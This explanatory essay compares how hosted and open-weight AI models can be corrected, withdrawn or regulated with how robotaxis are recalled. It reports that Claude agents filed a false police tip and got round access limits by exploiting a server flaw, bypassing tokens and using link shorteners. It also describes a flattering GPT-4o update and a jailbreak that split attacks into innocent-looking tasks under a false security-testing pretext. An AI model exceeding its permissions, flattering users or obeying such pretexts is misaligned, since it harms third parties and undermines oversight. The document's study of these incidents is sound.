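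Cloud companies run some copies of hosted models. Amazon has told customers of its Bedrock service that the models' developers, including Anthropic, can't see their requests or the answers. This keeps customers' secrets from the developers, but it means Amazon has to detect misuse. Developers also need the cloud companies to withdraw a faulty version. They would still have to contact only a handful of companies, compared with the millions of people who own Teslas.

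### Users who want the safeguards to fail

Some users of hosted models spend a lot of time trying to talk them into helping with crimes, whereas a Waymo passenger can't persuade the car to run a red light. Some people are hostile to robotaxis too, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers had used Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. They split the work into tasks that each looked innocent, and told Claude it was working for a security company doing defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent ten days investigating its extent and suspending the accounts involved as it found them.

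The central logs let Anthropic connect the accounts and warn the targets. But after Anthropic suspended the accounts, the hackers could still come back under other names or use another company's model. Passengers banned by Waymo can also return under other names or switch companies, but they are unlikely to be working for a government.

Deliberate misuse also makes it harder to test statistically whether a repair worked. A long run of school bus encounters without an illegal pass is good evidence about Waymo's cars, because the bus drivers aren't trying to make the cars fail. A chatbot could refuse 30,000 dangerous requests and still comply with one worded slightly differently. Anyone who finds that wording can publish it, and thousands of others can use it before the developer blocks it. Developers therefore hire people to attack their models, and have to keep doing so after each repair.

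### The flattering update of April 2025

Most faults don't involve an attacker. In its best-known withdrawal, OpenAI pulled a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was too eager to please. It praised bad ideas, encouraged angry or impulsive users and agreed with their doubts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default personality was the same for all of them.

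OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what followed. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the faulty version for about four days.

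VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users, AI experts and former executives warned about the model's flattery. The flattery was crude enough to notice easily, and people posted examples online. OpenAI's monitoring also included user feedback, so the public complaints and the company's data probably reinforced each other.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests before release. It generally did well on standard sets of questions that measured personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

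That trial was a staged rollout, like Waymo's gradual releases, but OpenAI looks at the same kind of user ratings in its trials as it had used to train the new version. It had trained that version partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers, and it believes this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, such a trial will make a flattering model look like an improvement. Robotaxi companies have less of this problem, because passengers seldom like driving errors such as entering a construction zone.

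Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were worried about its tone and did not identify flattery as the problem. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat personality problems, deception and unreliable answers as possible reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some versions earlier, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It had not drawn attention to the April update because it expected the change to be minor.

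The rollback quickly reversed the sudden increase in flattery, but it also restored whatever tendency to flatter the earlier version had. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April.

Waymo would have had to file a recall for a safety defect, describing the fault and the remedy, and NHTSA would have published that description. OpenAI published its account voluntarily and decided what to include. The account is unusually frank about the tests, but no regulator was going to check whether the new tests worked.

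### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users were upset. Some had built their work around the old model, and others saw it as a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have it back.

The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people. Users protested again with petitions and a #keep4o campaign, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

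A subscriber who loses a model loses much less money than the owner of a Cybercab that Tesla has stopped supporting. But the Cybercab owner can buy another car, while only OpenAI could provide GPT-4o. Some protesters asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, which would have let them keep it permanently but left OpenAI unable to correct or withdraw the copies.

There was also a safety argument for removing GPT-4o. Several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged relatives to take their own lives. The protests against its removal are ambiguous evidence of its value. People may have been attached to it because it helped them or because it agreed with them too readily, and some of those who objected most strongly may have been the most exposed to its faults. Such attachment is a reason to give people longer notice and help moving to another model, but a weak reason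 to keep a model that the developer believes is harmful.

Waymo replaced its minivans in 2023 and faced no comparable protest. The newer cars still took passengers where they wanted to go.

### A false tip found ten weeks later

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because they were reading its answers. Mistakes can last much longer when an agent works alone, even inside the company that built it.

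In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

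On 18 July Claude reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), though a note from Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

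The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anyone who sees a Waymo car pass a school bus can tell whose car it is, but someone who receives a web form with the name left blank cannot tell that a machine filled it in, let alone which company to complain to. The developer's own monitoring therefore matters more for agents than for robotaxis.

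The tip was one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and described the real-world effects as minimal.

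In one of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's scientific tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands. Anthropic regards most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. But it thinks that in the case of the police tip Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it added that its view may change.

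Anthropic had already struggled to find this kind of event. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including one of a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found this set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

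Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The search was more thorough than any a carmaker could make of its customers' cars, but Anthropic ran it only after it knew what to look for.

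After discovering the false tip, Anthropic shut down the process that produced it and added a validation step for later tests. It also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reported that new tools blocked every case in the October report when Anthropic tested them, but engineers already had those cases when they built the tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that stops a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs and alerts a human.

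Anthropic was able to impose a broad restriction at once by cutting off internet access for its internal evaluations, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways in May 2026. Anthropic will also decide when to lift the restriction, which applies only to those evaluations, so customers' agents can still use the web. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

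### What developers must report

Anthropic disclosed these cases voluntarily. Laws on reporting AI incidents exist, but they mostly concern much more serious harm.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Duty in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
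| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

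SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power. They must report four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, while NHTSA can seek about $139 million for a related series of violations.

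The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the voluntary European code, which sets out one way to meet that duty. The EU's duty is broader than California's because it also covers serious harm to people's health, property or fundamental rights.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report of the false police tip, because the tip injured nobody and created no risk of catastrophe. The law also would not have required a report about the flattering version of GPT-4o. Waymo, by contrast, must tell NHTSA if one of its cars hits a parked van and causes $1,500 of damage, even if nobody is hurt.

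A reporting threshold as low as NHTSA's would not work for every chatbot mistake, because a billion users would generate millions of reports a day, too many for anyone to read. But legislators could add narrow categories of reportable incidents, such as a model gaining access to somebody else's computer without permission. These incidents are rare enough to report individually, and the people affected often can't discover them on their own.

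The public will also see less information about AI incidents than about car crashes. California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

### Who can order a hosted model to stop?

A developer needs no permit to offer a hosted model in the United States, so no agency can restrict that permit the way California's DMV restricted Waymo's. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties, but doesn't let officials switch a model off. Authorities have to rely on more general laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete algorithms as part of settlements, including the photo app maker Everalbum in 2021. State attorneys general can seek court orders. Both have to build a case that a company broke the law,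 which takes time.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

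Independent evaluators would examine the developers' models and report an imminent risk of this kind to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A slow evaluator could therefore know about a danger for some time before having to report it. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

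Even with the evaluator's finding, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court to block the model (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

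The draft puts the burden of proof on the government. Vehicle defect law does the same, but California's driverless permits do not. A pattern of near misses like the one that got Waymo barred from freeways would not meet that burden.

Court involvement could help because withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses across the country, and an administration could misuse that power against a company it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the bill partly to protect itself from such misuse. But a court can review an emergency order after it takes effect, and a short pause would often do less harm than a model that is helping someone build a biological weapon.

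The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits, since they would need no licence. Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would set standards for evaluators, but thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

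After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Neither bill has become law.

European authorities have more power, and the Commission can order a model recalled. When Italy's data protection authority announced on 31 March 2023 that OpenAI had to stop processing Italian users' data, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. During the block, some Italians still reached ChatGPT by using software that made them appear to be in another country.

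## What can be corrected after an AI model's weights are published?

OpenAI could block ChatGPT in Italy because the model ran on computers that the company controlled. It cannot block downloaded copies of gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b, which it released together as open-weight models.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't see how people use downloaded copies, because requests to those copies don't pass through its network. It therefore has no logs to search and no accounts to suspend. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the developer may not even know where the model has spread, because people modify their copies and pass them on, often across borders. They put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, at over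 3 million a month. That figure is a poor measure of the number of users, since one company's servers may download the same file many times and nobody counts privately shared copies.

The developer also cannot update or shut down copies that others have downloaded. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could roll back a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but had no way to reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b.

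Safeguards also become weaker. Anyone running the model can leave out a filter that checks requests and answers, because the filter is a separate program. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can remove those refusals with further training.

After a model's weights are published, the developer and anyone else can still try to reproduce a bad answer that a user reports, because they all have the same weights. Getting a repair to the people who have copies is the hard part.

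### Two attempts to withdraw a model

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2, which it had made by further training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The team took it down a few hours later. In a statement of 16 April that Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxicity, which checks whether a model produces abusive or hateful text.

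The deletion was far quicker than any of Waymo's or Tesla's recalls, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again. The article concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service almost immediately and kept offering it after the withdrawal. It also published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*. OctoAI therefore ran the kind of check that Microsoft had missed, although it had a commercial interest in a good result. The model was withdrawn over a missed test, not a failed one, so the withdrawal is no evidence that it was unusually dangerous.

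Google responded to an actual fault in Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In autumn 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, invented an accusation and linked to news stories that did not exist. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it. According to Android Authority, the company said it had never intended the model to answer consumers' factual questions, and it kept Gemma available to developers through an API.

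The removal probably did some good, because a casual visitor to a website is more likely than a developer to believe such an answer. But it changed nothing for people who already had the weights. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), Senator Blackburn objected that developers had built Gemma into hundreds of other applications. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded it, though that may well be the number of downloads.

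Blackburn also reported that Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when she asked it the same question. If so, Google already had a model without this fault but could not put the improvement into other people's copies of Gemma. She told the company to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could have done that with Gemini, but not with those copies of Gemma.

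### Why a private Tesla is easier to recall

Like a published model, a privately owned Tesla is no longer in its maker's possession, but it has an identification number, and a state has a record of its owner. Tesla can write to that owner and send the car new software. Copying the car would cost about as much as building the original.

A recall's completion rate means much less for a model than for a car, because people can copy weights for almost nothing. Tesla's Autopilot recall update reached 98.8% of the affected cars, and each update left one fewer car with the old software. If 98.8% of the people with a faulty model deleted it, any of the others could upload it again and make it as easy to get as before.

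If each person with a copy deletes it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that no copy survives among *n* people is *q*^*n*. When *q* is 98.8%, that chance is about 30% for 100 people and about 6 in a million for 1,000. Withdrawing the weights therefore has a reasonable chance of working only in the first minutes or hours, before many people have the file.

Owners' motives differ as well. A Tesla owner who ignores an update is usually busy or careless and does not want the car to run red lights, whereas somebody who uses a model to write malware wants the ability that a recall would remove. Car recalls rely on owners cooperating once they understand the danger. It is fair to assume the same cooperation for most faults in a model, but not for the most dangerous uses.

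Researchers are developing ways to identify models. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks hidden in the weights and statistical tests that can show whether one model is derived from another. These could help an investigator work out which model caused an incident, or help a developer enforce a licence. They would not help anyone find the people who have copies of a model and notify them of a recall.

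The comparison with cars can also make open models look worse than they are. A faulty car endangers anyone on the road, while a model on a laptop does nothing until somebody runs it. A user who gets poor answers from a model can replace it. Being unable to recall a model matters most when its user is careless with other people's safety or means to harm them.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and licences

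Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, which can remove a file even when its developer can't. Hugging Face bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down an altered model that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Other models from the same uploader stayed up, as did similar ones from other people. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed.

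The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed that model and left the others. Its rule is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is designed for, and a model without safeguards can help a security tester as well as a criminal. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but saw that as different from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. A takedown mainly stops people who could not, or would not, have removed them on their own.

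Hosting sites have a simpler decision when the file contains ordinary malware. On 26 November 2026 a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model collections on Hugging Face and found five that contained a hidden program for taking over Windows computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them. One copy was still available on another service, Ollama. Finding a hidden program in a file is much easier than finding out what a model will do when asked for help with a crime. Casper and colleagues list safety testing of thousands of models among the field's open problems.

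The most capable open models are too large for an ordinary laptop, so businesses often pay another company to run them. That company can add filters, install a corrected version or withdraw the model, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of keeping both open and proprietary models, argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to act. A cloud company that only rents out the computers will see less of how a model is used, since the customer chooses and controls the software.

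Licences can restrain some of the remaining users. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* apply to the weights "regardless of the source that you obtained it from", so they cover re-uploaded copies. Running Gemma as a service for others also counts as distribution under the terms. Google could use terms like these against an identifiable company with assets if it found out about a breach, but they are of little use against an anonymous user. Many developers also choose licences with hardly any conditions. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence in June 2026.

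### Testing the worst case before release

Because a published model is so hard to correct, the developer's best opportunity to fix problems comes before publication. OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become if a skilled attacker altered it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach what the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

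In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI based the tests on an imagined attacker who had technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They compared the result with three open-weight models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

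The altered model refused almost nothing. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web search. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of a professional-level set. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in any of these areas, and the company released it.

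This is a much better test than checking whether the version on the website refuses bad requests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. But "worst case" overstates what the test covers, because an attacker might gather more training material, build better tools around the model, or train it on the documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Attackers' tools and methods will also improve while the published weights stay the same, and OpenAI can't take the model back if a later test gives a worse result.

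### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another protection is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. They trained some on a full collection of text and others on a collection from which they had removed documents about biology that could help somebody make a weapon.

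The strictest filter removed every document that contained several terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main collection. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then tested the models on harmless subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models scored much lower on these subjects than the unfiltered one, and about as well on everything else tested.

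The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material left out of their training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after the main training. Earlier safeguards have generally failed within a few hundred steps.

The longest of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at a hypothetical rental price of $3 per processor-hour. A model 100 times larger might cost 100 times as much to retrain, which a serious criminal group could still afford. Finding suitable text and knowing how to use it may be bigger obstacles than the price, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a barrier the text would be.

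Another weakness of the filtered models was that they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage with a question, the models answered well. A second safeguard, added after training, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents together. An agent that can search the web might find such documents itself, although a person with the same search tool could too.

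How well filtering works also seems to depend heavily on how much the developer removes. OpenAI cut several biology collections roughly in half before training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had little effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full collections. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn the subject.

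Research from autumn 2026 is more encouraging. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that suppressed a subject, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also damaged some knowledge the researchers wanted to keep, but this trade-off improved in larger models.

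*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. This trend matters because the most capable models are far larger than those in most of these experiments. The paper still describes robust protection for open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

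All these methods require the developer to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous. A biology filter would not have stopped Gemma from inventing news stories. Hacking is harder to filter than biology because defending a network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

Developers can also delay full release, which is irreversible. They can first let a small group use the model, or publish only part of it and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody can run the whole model without them. Casper and colleagues discuss both options as stages before full release. Splitting a model slows it down because data has to travel back and forth, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. Encryption could let developers publish a model that people can use only with the developers' help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while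 gpt-oss-120b has over 100 billion.

### What openness makes easier to correct

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over corrections but lets other people make them. Outside researchers can study the model's internals as well as its answers, without needing an account that the developer could close. Casper and colleagues, who spend most of their paper on the risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced.

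R1 is also an example of repair by a third party. The model avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or repeated the official position on them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version retrained to answer questions on these subjects factually. Perplexity had identified about 300 censored topics and used about 40,000 prompts in the retraining. It didn't need DeepSeek's agreement, and other people could test the result or change it again. But the repair reached only those who chose Perplexity's version, and DeepSeek's own app kept the original behaviour.

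Wallace and colleagues cite R1 1776 as an example of an "uncensored" model, along with others whose makers had removed refusals. The grouping is understandable, since Perplexity had also trained R1 1776 to answer questions that the original model's developer had taught it to avoid. Whether such a change is a repair or a removal of safeguards depends on which questions the model ought to answer. Publishing the weights lets each user decide that, with both good and bad results.

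A downloaded model also can't change without its user's knowledge. A hospital that has spent months testing one can keep using exactly that version. ChatGPT's users had no such choice when OpenAI released the flattering update or removed GPT-4o. But the hospital has to watch for faults and install repairs itself, which a large organisation may do well and a small one may neglect.

Finally, users of open models depend less on one company's rules. In July 2026 a system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. Logs full of attack commands look much the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on the company's own computers and worked through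 more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from that month, presents the episode as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier. It is strong evidence of that, but whether openness makes AI safer overall also depends on how much it helps attackers. Hugging Face did not know at the time which model had driven the intrusion. The company advised others to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, and added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

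### The marginal-risk argument

In the best-known defence of open models, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues accept that a developer can neither monitor nor withdraw published weights. They argue that policy should depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of hosted models, search engines and other existing tools. If a model only repeats instructions found in any good library, restricting it will prevent little harm.

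Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose that anyone who warns of a danger should first describe the threat, then estimate how large it is without open models and how well existing defences work against it. Only then can they show how much risk open models add and whether society could adapt its defences. For example, a model can write fraudulent emails cheaply, but spam filters and browser warnings protect people whoever or whatever wrote the message. When Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this framework, they found that most had left out some of the steps, and that the evidence was too thin to establish how much risk open models add.

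OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, so releasing gpt-oss appeared to add little.

Every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose developers publish a model whenever it scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous abilities. Ten such releases could raise the best score by 30 points, although no single developer had added much. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also assessing a model's absolute risk. Open models stay in the baseline permanently, whereas retiring a hosted model can lower the baseline for hosted models.

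Something like this may have happened with hacking. In August 2025, the altered gpt-oss could not get through even a simple simulated network without hints. By September 2026, GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports, citing tests by Anthropic. In a separate set of tests, it complied with every harmful request after the testers removed its safeguards. The two hacking tests are too different to compare directly, and Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3. Still, open models have become more useful to hackers in a short time, through many releases.

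An open model is also riskier than a hosted one with the same test scores. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get in biology by tricking the hosted model. OpenAI can close that attacker's account, block the trick or withdraw o3, but someone who has gpt-oss can keep using it indefinitely.

Despite these objections, critics of open models still have to show that a model adds to the danger and weigh that added danger against benefits like those Hugging Face described. But a fair estimate of marginal risk has to cover all the years in which people will use the copies, and the release-day comparison covers only the first.

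### What a government can order

In June 2026, the US government used export control law to stop two hosted models much faster than it could have with a consumer protection case. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, Lawfare reported. The department cited a possible way round their safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

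Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Once people had downloaded the model, Z.ai could not have complied with a similar directive to switch it off, because the company had no way to disable their copies.

The European Union has a power designed specifically for AI models. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also request that the provider meet its ordinary duties under the Act, or reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale. Before the Commission makes a request, the EU's AI Office can open talks with the provider. If the provider of one of the highest-risk models offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close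 the matter.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to "request" measures under Article 93 of the EU AI Act as a power to require action. The Act backs it with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider cannot avoid the rule by giving a model away, because the Act's definition of making a model available covers commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*).

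If the European Commission asked a developer in Europe to recall an open-weight model that many people had already downloaded, the developer could delete its own files, ask Hugging Face to remove copies, warn users and publish a safer version. Companies that had built the model into products would probably cooperate, especially if they might be liable for harm. But Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers requests to providers, and a private person with a copy on a laptop is normally not one. The developer could therefore comply fully while that copy kept working.

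A foreign release would be harder still to deal with. The Act covers providers outside the EU if they put a model on the European market, and those with European customers have good reason to comply. A company with no staff, assets or sales in Europe might ignore the fine. Even if it withdrew the model, Europeans could download copies from sites outside Europe.

The same problem arises in American debates about banning dangerous open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews are pointless unless a government can ban the models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. The article compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding.

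Peng is right that a ban can't retrieve the weights, but it could keep a dangerous model out of popular apps, large hosting sites and commercial clouds, which would reduce careless and opportunistic misuse. A ban would do much less to stop a foreign intelligence service, and it would also take the model away from defenders such as Hugging Face's security staff. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips and rented computing power are obvious candidates because a large model needs both, but controlling them would do little about a model small enough to run on a laptop.

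Article 93 could be more effective if the AI Office learned of a serious danger while a developer was still testing a model with a small group or serving it only through an API. The developer could then fix the fault or keep the weights private.
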